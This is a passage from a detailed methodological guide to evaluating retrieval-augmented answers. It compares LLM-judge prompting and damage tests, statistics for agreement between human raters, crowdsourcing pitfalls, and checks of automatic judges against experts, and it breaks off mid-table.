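The mixture also makes the published results hard to interpret. Yamada and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini to score sample answers for clarity, insight and (where possible) factuality, then trained their model to produce answers more like the high-scoring ones. On 100 new questions, average clarity rose from 6.71 to 8.18 out of 10, while factuality rose by less than one point out of 100. The answers may have become less repetitive, better structured, or both. Because o3-mini also scored the answers before and after training, the model may also have learned features that o3-mini scores highly whether or not they make an answer clearer. People would have to read both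 sets of answers to tell which of these changes occurred.

Hu and colleagues asked their judge about six qualities in one prompt. The scoring version first names five criteria, including readability and diversity, but the six it lists for scoring include neither. It also defines "logical" partly as clear and easy to understand, which overlaps with clarity. Even so, the judge's verdicts sometimes differed between qualities. In one comparison with a simplified version of their system, on computer science texts, the full system won 52% to 55% of the time on five criteria but only 43% on clarity. Clarity in the comparisons included avoiding verbosity, so the full system may have done worse on it because its answers were wordier.

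### One prompt per quality

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critical review of LLM judges, reports earlier findings that they often follow their own idea of a criterion instead of the one in the prompt, and confuse qualities such as fluency and relevance. A good prompt therefore also lists what the judge should ignore. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) has a useful model. Its fluency prompt tells the judge not to penalise false claims, a casual tone or deliberate headings and lists, but to count stray symbols and corrupted markup if they disrupt reading. If two answers have comparable problems, the judge must call a tie. A prompt for redundancy could follow the same pattern:

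> Rate only repetition. Ignore the answer's length and whether its claims are true, relevant, well cited or well written. First list each sentence that adds no new information, and quote the earlier words it repeats. Then give a score from 1 to 5.

The list lets a person check the score in seconds, and decide whether a repeat was a useful summary.

Separate prompts are meant to prevent the halo effect, in which a general impression of a text influences every score, but it is less certain how much they help. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with one criterion per prompt and with the whole rubric at once. The judges agreed with one another more than with people under both methods, on all seven sets of texts rated on scales. Separate prompts evidently don't remove the errors that judges share,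 but they do show which question a score answers. Rao and Callison-Burch also note that the cost rises much less than the number of requests.

Human raters can show a halo effect too, so evaluators can't assume that people keep the qualities apart just because an LLM judge doesn't. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured how strongly 12 LLM judges' scores for different essay traits correlated after a statistical adjustment. The average correlation was 0.26, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49. For trained human raters, it ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 when the adjustment used only human scores, and from 0.36 to 0.59 when it also used the judges' scores. The paper therefore leaves open whether LLM judges separate the traits better or worse than people do.

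### What YESciEval found

Another way to test a judge is to damage an answer on purpose and see whether the right score falls. This doesn't require human ratings, because the tester already knows which version is worse. D'Souza, Babaei Giglou and Münch (2025), in *YESciEval*, did this with answers to scientific questions. They used 348 research questions from 33 fields, each with the abstracts of five papers, and 73 biomedical questions with up to 40 abstracts each. Four open-weight models from 2024 wrote answers, and the same four then judged them from 1 to 5 on nine criteria:

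- cohesion, conciseness and readability
- coherence, integration of sources and relevance
- correctness, completeness and informativeness.

For each criterion, the researchers made one subtly damaged version of every answer and one severely damaged version. To damage cohesion subtly, for instance, they swapped the last two sentences, and to damage it severely they shuffled them all. These are the average scores before and after severe damage, calculated from the published results for the 105 multi-field questions in the test set:

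| Criterion | Severe damage | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral Large | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conciseness | A redundant sentence after every sentence | 4.8 → 1.4 | 4.8 → 1.2 | 4.7 → 1.7 | 4.2 → 2.4 |
| Readability | An informal tweet added | 4.8 → 2.3 | 5.0 → 2.1 | 4.9 → 3.0 | 4.4 → 3.9 |
| Coherence | A sentence of sports news added | 4.8 → 2.6 | 5.0 → 3.5 | 4.8 → 3.4 | 5.0 → 4.3 |
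| Cohesion | All sentences shuffled | 4.8 → 3.8 | 4.9 → 4.3 | 4.7 → 3.6 | 5.0 → 4.9 |

The judges detected repetition well, and the three larger models deducted about two points even for a single redundant sentence at the end. The judges were much worse at detecting disorder, and the smallest model hardly lowered its score when every sentence was out of place. Some of this leniency may be justified, because many of the answers describe one paper after another, and reordering such a list does little harm.

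D'Souza and colleagues then retrained the smallest model. Training it only on judgments of undamaged answers made its scoring even more lenient. After further training on a mixture of damaged and undamaged answers, it gave the lowest possible score, 1.0, to every severely damaged answer in the first three rows of the table. But it still gave the shuffled answers 4.5, so their conclusion that it had become a robust judge doesn't hold for order. It may also have detected added text by learning to recognise a particular sentence, because the same sports sentence appears in published examples of answers on quite different subjects.

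The design has two other weaknesses. The researchers used the same added sentences to test coherence, relevance, correctness and informativeness, so a judge that only notices something odd would pass all four tests. They also scored each damaged answer only on the criterion it was meant to damage, so a judge that lowered its scores on every criterion whenever it saw a fault would have passed easily.

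### A damage test for any judge

Evaluators can fix both weaknesses by giving each quality its own kind of damage and scoring every damaged answer on every quality. The test should start from good answers, such as this one, Answer D:

1. Systolic pressure fell 6 mmHg with the app and 2 mmHg with usual care [p1].
2. The researchers assigned people to the groups at random, so the app probably caused the difference [p1].
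3. However, 16 people left the app group and only six left usual care, so the true benefit may be smaller [p2].
4. The researchers followed nobody beyond 12 weeks, so the trial cannot show whether the benefit lasts [p2].

| Change to Answer D | Score that should fall |
|---|---|
| Keep sentence 1 first, then put the others in the order 4, 3, 2 | Logical coherence |
| End with "And who knows if it lasts, because nobody got checked after 12 weeks!" | Consistent style |
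| Replace sentence 3 with "However, differential attrition (16 versus six) may inflate the effect estimate [p2]" | Clear language, for a non-specialist |
| Move sentence 1 to the end and reword the joins | Placement |
| After sentence 1, add "In other words, the drop was larger among app users" | Redundancy |
| Change 6 mmHg to 9 | None of the five |
| After sentence 1, add "App users also walked 1,900 more steps a day [p1]" | None of the five |

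Each edit has to damage only one quality. Shuffling every sentence would usually move the main finding too, so the placement score should fall along with the coherence score. Moving sentence 1 without rewording the others would also damage coherence, because "the difference" in sentence 2 would no longer refer to anything.

The last two changes are controls. If a wrong number lowers the clarity score, that score is partly measuring accuracy. If the sentence about steps lowers the redundancy score as much as the repeated point does, the judge is penalising length.

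About 20 answers should be enough to reveal a serious problem. The evaluator first scores the undamaged answers twice to see how much the scores vary on their own. Then, for each kind of damage, they count the answers for which the score it was meant to lower fell by at least one point while the other four stayed within that variation. Suppose that duplicating a point lowers the average redundancy score from 4.8 to 3.1. If the average coherence score falls only from 4.7 to 4.6, the judge has distinguished repetition from incoherence. If it falls to 3.5, the coherence prompt probably needs an instruction to ignore repetition.

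Human raters can take the same test if they don't see two versions of the same answer in a row. A judge that passes can notice these faults, but its scores may not match how much the faults bother a reader.

### Length and polish

A judge can also be swayed by features that nobody asked it to rate. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five models from 2024 and 2025 pairs of answers that should have tied. In one set, both answers had the same content, but one used markdown (headings, bold type and lists) and the other was plain prose. In another, one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other. Each figure below is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the formatted or longer answer, minus the share in which it chose the other one:

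| Judge | Formatted | Longer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Four of the five models strongly prefer formatting, which isn't necessarily wrong, because headings can help someone find a result. But two people who judged 30 of the formatting pairs chose markdown only 57% of the time on average, while the same four models chose it 73% to 97% of the time. With so few pairs, readers' true preference could be much stronger or weaker than this, though it is probably not as strong as the models'.

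The evidence on length bias is mixed. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured it in 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of general chatbot questions, and found almost none, with every judge scoring below 0.011. The test used one prompt and one definition of the bias, which the paper lists as limitations. Soumik found larger effects, possibly because the pairs were artificial. The direction of the bias also differs between models, so it is sensible to test the judge in use.

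A judge can also agree with human ratings because it scores polished answers higher. One of Rao and Callison-Burch's sets contained answers by ChatGPT and by Reddit users to questions from a forum for simple explanations. A rule that predicted the human rating only from who had written the answer was right 68% of the time. None of the judges, including the three current LLMs, did significantly better.

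*Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026), which is about judging research ideas, proposes three checks that adapt easily to RAG answers. The first changes the presentation but keeps the substance, and the score should stay the same. The second changes the substance, and the score should change. The third compares a strong but plain text with a weak but polished one, and the judge should prefer the strong one. All three are necessary, because a judge that gives every answer a 4 would pass the first check perfectly. For the walking trial, an evaluator could add headings, bold type and a confident introduction to Answer A, then ask the judge whether it or the plain Answer D is more trustworthy.

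The simplest protection is to remove formatting before anyone rates coherence, language or redundancy, and to rate layout separately. As with completeness, every system should get the same word limit, and a table of scores should include the average answer length.

### Clear to whom?

Published instructions differ on what counts as good style. D'Souza and colleagues' readability scale rewards academic conventions. The instructions for human raters in *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) treat simple and complex English as equal, and the fluency prompt described above does not count "not academic enough" as a defect. An explanation of the walking trial in everyday words could lose marks on D'Souza and colleagues' scale but score well under the other two sets of instructions.

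Each of these suits different readers, so none is wrong. Gienapp and colleagues ask only that the register fit the request. A trial statistician understands "differential attrition" without effort, but a patient would have to look it up. The term is more exact than "more people left one group than the other" because it implies a known source of bias.

The question about clear language has to name a reader, for example "a doctor who doesn't do research" or "a member of the project team". Ideally, the raters are readers of that kind, because specialists are poor judges of what newcomers will understand, and newcomers can't tell whether a simpler phrase has lost an important condition. If an answer has to serve both groups, each should rate it, and their scores shouldn't be averaged. A 5 from specialists and a 1 from patients would average 3, which describes neither group's experience. An answer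 with such a split probably needs two versions, or a short definition of each technical term where it first appears.

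## Collecting human ratings

An evaluator planning a rating study first has to find raters who resemble the eventual readers, then decide what the raters see, whether they judge one answer or two at a time, how many questions they answer, how many of them rate each answer, and how to handle disagreements. Most of the evidence on these choices compares how closely raters agree, so this section explains the agreement figures first.

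### Kappa, alpha and intraclass correlation

Suppose two raters score ten answers about the walking trial from 1 to 5, first for completeness and then for faithfulness:

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness, rater 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Completeness, rater 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
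| Faithfulness, rater 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Faithfulness, rater 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

For each quality, the raters give eight of the ten answers the same score and differ by one point on the other two, so raw agreement is 80%.

Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance if each handed out the same mix of scores at random:

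kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

For completeness, chance agreement is 0.20 and kappa is 0.60/0.80 = 0.75. For faithfulness, each rater gave nine 5s and one 4, so chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is −0.02/0.18 = −0.11.

Kappa in this form treats a 4 against a 5 as no better than a 1 against a 5. Krippendorff's alpha can take the size of the difference into account:

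alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement).

For numerical scores, the observed disagreement is the average squared difference between two scores for the same answer, which is 0.2 for both qualities. The expected disagreement is the average squared difference between any two scores in the pool, which is 4.4 for completeness and 0.19 for faithfulness. Alpha is therefore 0.95 for completeness and −0.06 for faithfulness. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, which makes it popular for crowdsourcing.

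A common single-rater form of the intraclass correlation (ICC), which Mangold and Hoffmann used in their trial, is:

ICC = variance between answers / (variance between answers + variance between raters + remaining variance).

This form of the ICC gives 2.22/(2.22 + 0.01 + 0.09) = 0.96 for completeness and −0.13 for faithfulness. Other forms give different values, so researchers should state which form they used when they publish an ICC.

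| | Completeness | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Kappa | 0.75 | −0.11 |
| Alpha | 0.95 | −0.06 |
| ICC | 0.96 | −0.13 |

Agreement between raters on faithfulness is low because nearly every score is a 5 and the raters gave their few lower scores to different answers. The scores are good evidence that faithfulness is generally high, but they are useless for ranking the answers. *MARCH* (2025), a test built on ambiguous questions, reports a low kappa on one item because nearly all raters answered "Yes", and concludes that the raters were consistent. That is a fair conclusion, but it doesn't show whether they would have noticed a bad answer. Adding a few answers with known errors would settle this.

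Some researchers avoid the problem by using Randolph's kappa, which sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of possible scores. This kappa would be 0.75 for both qualities here, which hides that the faithfulness scores can't separate good answers from bad ones.

All these measures have rules of thumb. Krippendorff advised relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and drawing only tentative conclusions from data with an alpha between 0.667 and 0.80. For the ICC, *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) uses common bands, in which values below 0.5 are poor and values from 0.75 to 0.9 are good. But as the example shows, the same raters can meet or miss these thresholds depending on how varied the answers are.

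### Who rates

Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, are the cheapest raters, but they can agree with one another without measuring what the evaluator wanted. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, reanalysed 1,600 news summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had rated on four qualities. Each crowdworker's scores correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four, but the crowd's average scores hardly correlated with the experts' (0.01 to 0.07). The crowd's scores varied with the article being summarised, but not measurably with which of 16 systems had written the summary, so they would not have helped in choosing a system. The experts' scores did differ between systems, though this doesn't prove that the experts were right. The procedures also differed, because the experts saw one another's scores before a second round of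 rating.

In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 crowdworkers labelled texts from published studies and agreed with the human annotators less than language models did.

Crowdworkers may also hand the task to a chatbot. In a short survey run in mid-2025, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, flagged likely AI use by 8% of participants on the recruitment platform Prolific and 84% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, based on copying, pasting and the participants' own admissions. Some flags may have been wrong, but that can't explain such a large gap. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced suspected AI use, but 29% of the responses were then irrelevant or close to empty. Flagged participants were no faster than the others, so rejecting quick submissions won't catch them. They did worse on a comprehension question (67% correct against 91%), so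 such questions are worth including. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowdworkers reported seeing AI-written responses. A bare rating gives an evaluator even less to inspect than free text, so raters should sometimes have to quote the words that justify a score.

Crowdworkers can reasonably judge whether an answer about research documents is easy to follow, but someone who knows the field should judge whether it reports a technical passage correctly. Experts on the exact topic may judge this differently from people who only know the field.

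### What the raters see

Raters can only judge faithfulness if they see the retrieved passages. They agree much more when they have something definite to compare the answer with. For *Judge's Verdict* (2025), three experts compared each of 1,994 RAG answers with a reference answer and scored it 0, 0.5 or 1, with an alpha of 0.79. For *PULSAR* (2026), three specialists checked two systems' answers for 64 listed facts and reached a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for three or more raters) of 0.89. The reference isn't the only explanation for the agreement in *Judge's Verdict*, because the raters also had to reach 80% accuracy in a pilot of 350 tasks. If a reference is faulty, raters who share it will agree on the wrong score.

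Raters shouldn't know which system wrote an answer, which usually means putting every answer into the same format. However, reformatting can affect the ratings. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* reformatted reports from six systems, and its experts ranked those from Elicit lower than the automatic scores did. The paper suggests that the reformatting may have been partly responsible. Someone should therefore compare a few reformatted answers with the originals before rating begins.

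### One answer or two

Gienapp and colleagues compared pairwise and pointwise rating in their 2025 crowdsourcing study. They first hired 34 writers to answer the 301 questions of the TREC 2024 RAG track, using 20 retrieved passages per question. For each question, one person wrote a bulleted list, another an essay and a third a news article, each about 250 words long with citations. GPT-4o followed the same instructions to write one answer in each format, so there were 903 human and 903 model answers. The researchers replayed the writers' typing to catch AI use, and had 86 answers redone after these and other checks. A human answer took about ten minutes and cost $2.89, while all 903 model answers together cost $23.32.

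For 65 of the questions, 420 workers from Prolific then compared the six answers in pairs. Five workers judged each of 1,352 pairs on seven questions, making 47,320 judgments. Six questions covered qualities from the ten-part taxonomy, such as which response "looks at more aspects of the topic?" for broad coverage, and the seventh asked which was better overall. As a check on the method, five workers also rated each of 47 answers on its own, using four-point scales. Average agreement was as follows:

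| Judgments | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Pairs, all workers | 0.19 |
| Pairs, without the least competent workers | 0.41 |
| Pairs, also without those that were hard to tell apart | 0.48 |
| Single answers, without the least competent workers | 0.21 |

A statistical model estimated each worker's competence from their pattern of agreement with other workers. The researchers dropped roughly the lowest-scoring quarter, then set aside 290 pairs on which the workers had reached no majority for most questions. Both steps remove disagreement by design, so alpha was bound to rise, and a new group of workers might not reach 0.48. Gienapp and colleagues consider the corrected labels reliable, but 0.48 is well below Krippendorff's threshold of 0.667. Better raters alone would not have produced agreement on the difficult pairs, since three of the researchers judged 30 of them and reached an average alpha of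 only 0.03.

The comparison between 0.41 and 0.21 is fairer, because both sets of judgments had the same correction, and it is good evidence for pairwise rating. One reason for the difference is that people use scales differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, raters' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 out of 5, and the share of 1s and 5s they gave ranged from 10% to 81%. Raters choosing between two items agreed more closely. Gienapp and colleagues also found that the order of the answers had almost no effect.

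Pairwise rating can't show whether either answer is good enough to use, and the number of pairs grows quickly as more answers are compared. Based on the published totals, comparing six answers in all 15 pairs cost about $41 per question, while rating each answer separately would have cost about $26. Han and colleagues compared each of 11 models with the same human-written answer, which took 11 comparisons per question instead of 55.

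Comparing answers in pairs is better for deciding which of two systems people prefer, or which answer is easier to follow. For faithfulness and completeness, a rater can check each answer against the passages or a list of facts, which also shows what to fix.

### What the crowdworkers preferred

Gienapp and colleagues turned the comparisons into grades from 1 to 6, with 6 for the best of the six answers to a question. The average grades for overall quality were:

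| Style | Written by people | Written by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Bulleted list | 3.3 | 4.9 |
| Essay | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| News article | 2.5 | 3.6 |

Lists scored especially high for being easy to follow, averaging 4.8 compared with 2.9 for essays and 2.8 for news. GPT-4o's answers scored significantly higher on every quality except broad and deep coverage. But the workers didn't check facts, so a list with an invented claim could have scored just as high.

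The model's answers scored slightly above 20 for Flesch reading ease, while the human answers and the documents they cited both scored about 50. But the workers found the model's answers easier to follow (3.9 against 3.1), which is another reason to distrust the formula.

Overlap scores did little better. The researchers took the best answer to each question as the reference and ranked the other five by their similarity to it, using BERTScore, ROUGE-L and BLEU, another measure of shared word sequences. The correlations with the workers' rankings were between 0.09 and 0.34, and no higher than 0.48 even when only the best and worst of the five were compared.

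GPT-4o also judged the pairs, at a cost of $44.70. Its agreement with the workers' combined verdicts was between 0.00 and 0.16, depending on the quality being judged and the prompt. Its verdicts on different qualities were highly correlated, which suggests that they reflected one general preference.

That result is a poor guide to current judges. GPT-4o dates from 2024, the researchers gave it no worked examples, and they compared its verdicts with those of workers who often disagreed with each other. The choice of raters may matter even more. Narayanan found that a single judge, Qwen2.5-32B, had an average correlation of 0.55 with experts and 0.04 with crowdworkers on the same summaries. The smallest model in that family had a correlation of only 0.13 with the experts, but nearly the same correlation with the crowdworkers as the 32B model. So the low figures for GPT-4o may partly reflect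 what crowdworkers look for. They are a good reason to test any judge before using it, but not evidence of how well a 2026 model would do. The comparison of pairwise and pointwise rating by people doesn't depend on the judge model, so it is probably less out of date.

### One question or several

People answer a single question about overall quality by different standards. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, one expert's preferences mostly followed relevance and completeness, while another's followed relevance and whether the citations supported the claims. Asking about each quality separately shows what a preference is based on, but it takes longer. Experts needed 45 to 50 minutes to read and rank three long reports, and 90 minutes when they also judged relevance, completeness and citations. At their average pay of $31 an hour, each set of three cost about $25 for ranking alone and $47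 with the separate judgments.

Gienapp and colleagues checked whether crowdworkers could tell the qualities apart. The correlations between qualities (Kendall's tau) ranged from 0.18, for logical coherence and broad coverage, to 0.57, for broad and deep coverage, with a mean of 0.37. Overall quality correlated most strongly with which response "better answers the query" (0.52). The researchers take the low correlations as a sign that the workers distinguished the qualities. The pattern makes sense, but noise also lowers correlations, and random answers would have produced values near zero. Broad and deep coverage overlapped enough that one question could probably replace both.

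Raters can also judge each sentence instead of the whole answer. Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *CQA-EVAL*, had six physicians do both for 300 answers to patients' questions, written by doctors, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B. Three physicians rated each answer. For the sentence ratings, they judged up to six sentences per answer, each in context. Agreement, as Randolph's kappa on three-point ratings, depended on the quality:

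| Quality | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Communicating risks | 0.24 | 0.43 |

This makes sense because a rater can check a factual claim by reading one sentence, but a sentence that looks irrelevant alone may be a necessary step in the answer. Risks are hard to rate by sentence or by whole answer because the rater has to notice what is missing. When the researchers combined the sentence ratings into one verdict per answer, agreement on risks fell to 0.27, so the improvement in the table may not be real.

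The high agreement on correctness also needs careful interpretation. When the ratings were combined into one verdict per answer, agreement was 0.88, which for a yes-or-no verdict means that pairs of raters agreed 94% of the time. The average correctness score was about 0.97 out of 1. If that means the physicians passed about 97% of answers, two raters who each passed 97% at random would also agree 94% of the time. The physicians were surely not guessing, but there were too few errors to show whether they would catch the same ones.

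Physicians, paid $25 an hour, took 460 seconds (about $3.19) to rate an answer sentence by sentence and 239 seconds (about $1.66) to rate it as a whole. Ratings of only three sentences correlated above 0.8 with ratings of six, and cost about as much as rating the whole answer. Rating three sentences is a sensible way to save money when comparing systems, but a bad way to decide whether to trust a particular answer, since checking three sentences out of eight would miss a single false one five times in eight.

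Sentence ratings may also reduce the bias towards long answers. The doctors' answers were the shortest, and their average correctness was 0.78 when physicians rated whole answers but 0.99 when they rated individual sentences. Physicians rating whole answers may have marked short ones down for saying less, which is a matter of completeness, not correctness. For answers about research documents, it makes sense to judge faithfulness sentence by sentence, and relevance and completeness over the whole answer.

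### How many raters

Averaging several raters reduces noise. If r is the reliability of one rater, the reliability of the average of k raters is given by the Spearman–Brown formula:

reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

If we take alpha as a rough value for r, the average of five crowdworkers with an alpha of 0.19 has a reliability of 0.54. Reaching 0.75 would take 13 of them, but only five if alpha were 0.41. A single rater with the 0.79 reported in *Judge's Verdict* would exceed 0.75, so training raters and giving them a reference can save far more than it costs. *PainterBench* (2026), a test of AI drawings, estimates r from a pilot of 30 items before fixing the number of raters, which would work equally well for RAG answers. Adding raters doesn't help if they are measuring the wrong thing, as Narayanan's crowdworkers were.

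With a fixed budget, every extra rating of one answer means one fewer rating of another. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating more documents once gave more stable rankings of systems than rating half as many twice. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that rating fewer items more times each, up to 100, could instead make comparisons more reproducible. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that more raters are needed when the analysis accounts for each rater's habits, with the number rising from 40 to 100 in one dataset.

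Much of this is probably because raters disagree for different reasons. People have different opinions about what is offensive, so a study of offensiveness needs many raters to represent those opinions. Whether p2 supports a sentence is mostly a matter of fact, so it is a better use of time to have one rater carefully judge each of many answers, and a second rater judge some of them to measure agreement. Thakur and colleagues made a similar choice at TREC, judging one citation per sentence so that they could cover more topics.

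### When raters disagree

A good rule can prevent some disagreements. Han and colleagues told raters to choose the more truthful of two answers and to consider helpfulness only if they couldn't choose on truthfulness. Under this rule, Answer B ranks above Answer A because A makes a false claim about a year, even though A covers more. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided the result. A pair with no majority counted as a tie.

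The way ties are counted can change an agreement figure a lot. The experts in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* agreed on 55.0% of pairs when one expert's tie and the other's preference counted as disagreement. The paper reports 82.9% with half credit for such cases, but half credit could raise 55.0% to 77.5% at most, so the higher figure was apparently calculated with full credit. If so, the experts preferred opposite answers on only about 17% of pairs. Agreement was also higher when the systems differed clearly in quality, so figures from studies of different systems aren't comparable.

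Discussion settles many disagreements, often because one rater missed something in the source, but it also makes the raters less independent. Narayanan reports that alpha among the experts who rated the news summaries rose from 0.41 to 0.71 after they saw one another's scores. Evaluators should therefore calculate agreement before any discussion and keep the original scores.

Raters also don't always give the same score when they see the same item again. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two answers were and saw some pairs a second time in reverse order. They repeated their exact score in 16 to 19 of 24 cases, depending on the question. Two different raters are unlikely to agree more often than one rater repeats a score.

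### Satisfaction is not accuracy

Raters who agree completely may be agreeing only about how an answer feels to use, not whether it is correct. Froma, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants*. They asked 112 people nine questions about a 406-page flight manual, with a bonus for correct answers. Each person could search the manual or ask a RAG assistant, which used a Llama 3 model with 3, 8 or 70 billion parameters. The task took 25 minutes on average and paid about £12.88. Two people marked the answers, with a kappa of 0.90.

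| Model | Accuracy of people's answers | Satisfaction score | "I can rely on the AI assistant" (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | Significantly lower than the others | 7.0 | 3.8 |
| 8 billion | About the same as the largest | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| 70 billion | About the same as the middle one | 7.7 | 4.2 |

People who used the smallest model got the most questions wrong but were almost as satisfied as those who used the largest. The middle model had the lowest satisfaction score, although its users were about as accurate as those who used the largest. Satisfaction and reliance differed clearly only between the middle and largest models.

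Participants each used only one assistant and never learned which answers were wrong, so they had little basis for judging accuracy. Most readers of RAG answers are in the same position. With about 37 people per model, the study could also have missed modest differences in satisfaction. Many participants repeated an error on one question, which asked how long a plane takes to turn around. The assistant often gave the time for a full circle instead of a half turn, and they copied the figure even when the text in front of them mentioned 360 degrees.

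Satisfaction is still worth measuring, since people won't use a tool they dislike. Evaluators should give it its own score rather than average it with accuracy or use it as a substitute for accuracy.

### Two raters and one week

The following plan suits one system and 100 short answers about research papers. It assumes that the questions, retrieved passages and lists of vital facts are ready, and that at least one rater knows the field. We guess from the times above that each answer takes 15 minutes to rate, so each person spends about 17 hours rating.

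1. **Monday.** Write a definition and two examples for each quality. Both raters score five practice answers, compare their scores and reword anything they read differently.
2. **Tuesday.** Both raters separately score the same 20 answers, plus four with planted errors, in different random orders. They calculate raw agreement and alpha for each quality before discussing anything.
3. **Wednesday and Thursday.** Each rater scores 40 of the remaining 80 answers, and rescores three from Tuesday without looking at the earlier scores.
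4. **Friday.** Each rater checks every serious error that the other reported and ten answers that the other passed. They settle differences with the paper open, and a colleague decides any that remain.

For each answer, the rater first scores its usefulness from 1 to 5 without opening the sources. Next, they check each sentence against the passages and note any serious errors. Last, they mark which vital facts the whole answer contains and whether it addresses the question.

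If the raters disagree badly about a quality on Tuesday, they should reword its definition and score the 20 answers again. If that doesn't help, it is better to report the two raters' scores separately than to average them. Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of agreement. If the raters agree on 17 of them, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 95%. To compare two systems in the same week, the team can use 50 questions and have the same rater score both systems' answers to each question, so that one person's strictness affects both systems equally.

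## Testing an automatic judge against people

An LLM judge can score answers much faster than people can. To find out whether people would give similar scores, evaluators have them rate a sample of the same answers, which researchers call a meta-evaluation. The result depends on the raters, the questions and the systems as well as on the judge, so saying that a judge "agrees with humans" means little without those details.

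### Systems, answers and qualities

A judge can agree with people about which system is better, how good a single answer is, or how an answer does on one quality. It can succeed at one of these and fail at another. Suppose two systems answer three questions about the walking trial, and people and a judge score each answer from 1 to 5:

| Question | System X, people | System X, judge | System Y, people | System Y, judge |
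|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Average | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The judge's average score for each system matches the human average, with Y scoring higher. But within each system, the judge's scores correlate at −0.5 with people's, so they would be a bad guide to which answers need fixing.

*Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) tested a RAG assistant that answers students' questions about university policy. GPT-5.4 and human raters scored its answers from 0 to 2. For groundedness (faithfulness to the retrieved text), GPT-5.4 averaged 1.67 and the human raters 1.63, but their agreement on individual answers was only 0.40 by kappa. For correctness, GPT-5.4 gave higher scores than the human raters (1.44 against 1.24 on average), and kappa was 0.14, barely above chance.

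If the judge is only used to choose between systems, it is enough that it agrees with people about which systems are better. If it is used to pick out bad answers for a person to check, it has to be right about individual answers. If developers use its completeness score to decide what to improve, that score has to match people's ratings of completeness, not just their overall opinion of the answers.

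### What experts made of ScholarQA-CS2

The most thorough test at all three levels is *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, which examines ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark of 100 real users' questions about computer science and another 100 for development. Systems answer with long, cited reports. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash (a 2025 model), calculates four scores and averages them:

- answer recall, the share of a rubric's key points that the report covers
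- answer relevance, the share of paragraphs that address the question
- citation precision, the share of citations that at least partly support their claim
- citation recall, the share of claims that their citations fully support.

Claude Opus 4 gathers the key points from several systems' reports on the question into a rubric. Experts who compared these rubrics with two alternatives preferred them 70% of the time. Human-written rubrics won only 28% of their comparisons.

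To test the benchmark, five experts with graduate degrees, four of them in computer science, ranked reports from six systems, three reports at a time. Two experts judged each of the resulting 600 pairs. The benchmark agreed with the experts on 51.6% of pairs, and the experts agreed with each other on 55.0%. With ties as a third possible verdict, random guessing would agree with an expert a third of the time. The benchmark did nearly as well as a second expert, but that is a modest standard because the experts disagreed on 45% of pairs.

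Kendall's tau between the benchmark and the experts was 0.40 for ranking the systems. The final rankings put 11 of the 15 pairs of systems in the same order. A random ranking would do at least as well about one time in seven. Most of the disagreement concerned Elicit, which the benchmark ranked second and the experts fifth. Tau rises to 0.70 without Elicit, but 0.40 is the safer figure because the researchers removed Elicit after seeing the results. For single reports, tau was 0.25, and only 0.36 where the experts agreed with each other.

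The researchers then had experts rate the same four qualities as the benchmark, as well as giving an overall preference. In one round, four "near-experts" chose 20 existing questions close to their own fields. In the other, five "deep experts" wrote 25 questions about topics they knew intimately. The table shows how often each benchmark score favoured the same report as the expert:

| Benchmark score | Near-experts' overall preference | Near-experts' rating of the same quality | Deep experts' overall preference | Deep experts' rating of the same quality |
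|---|---|---|---|---|
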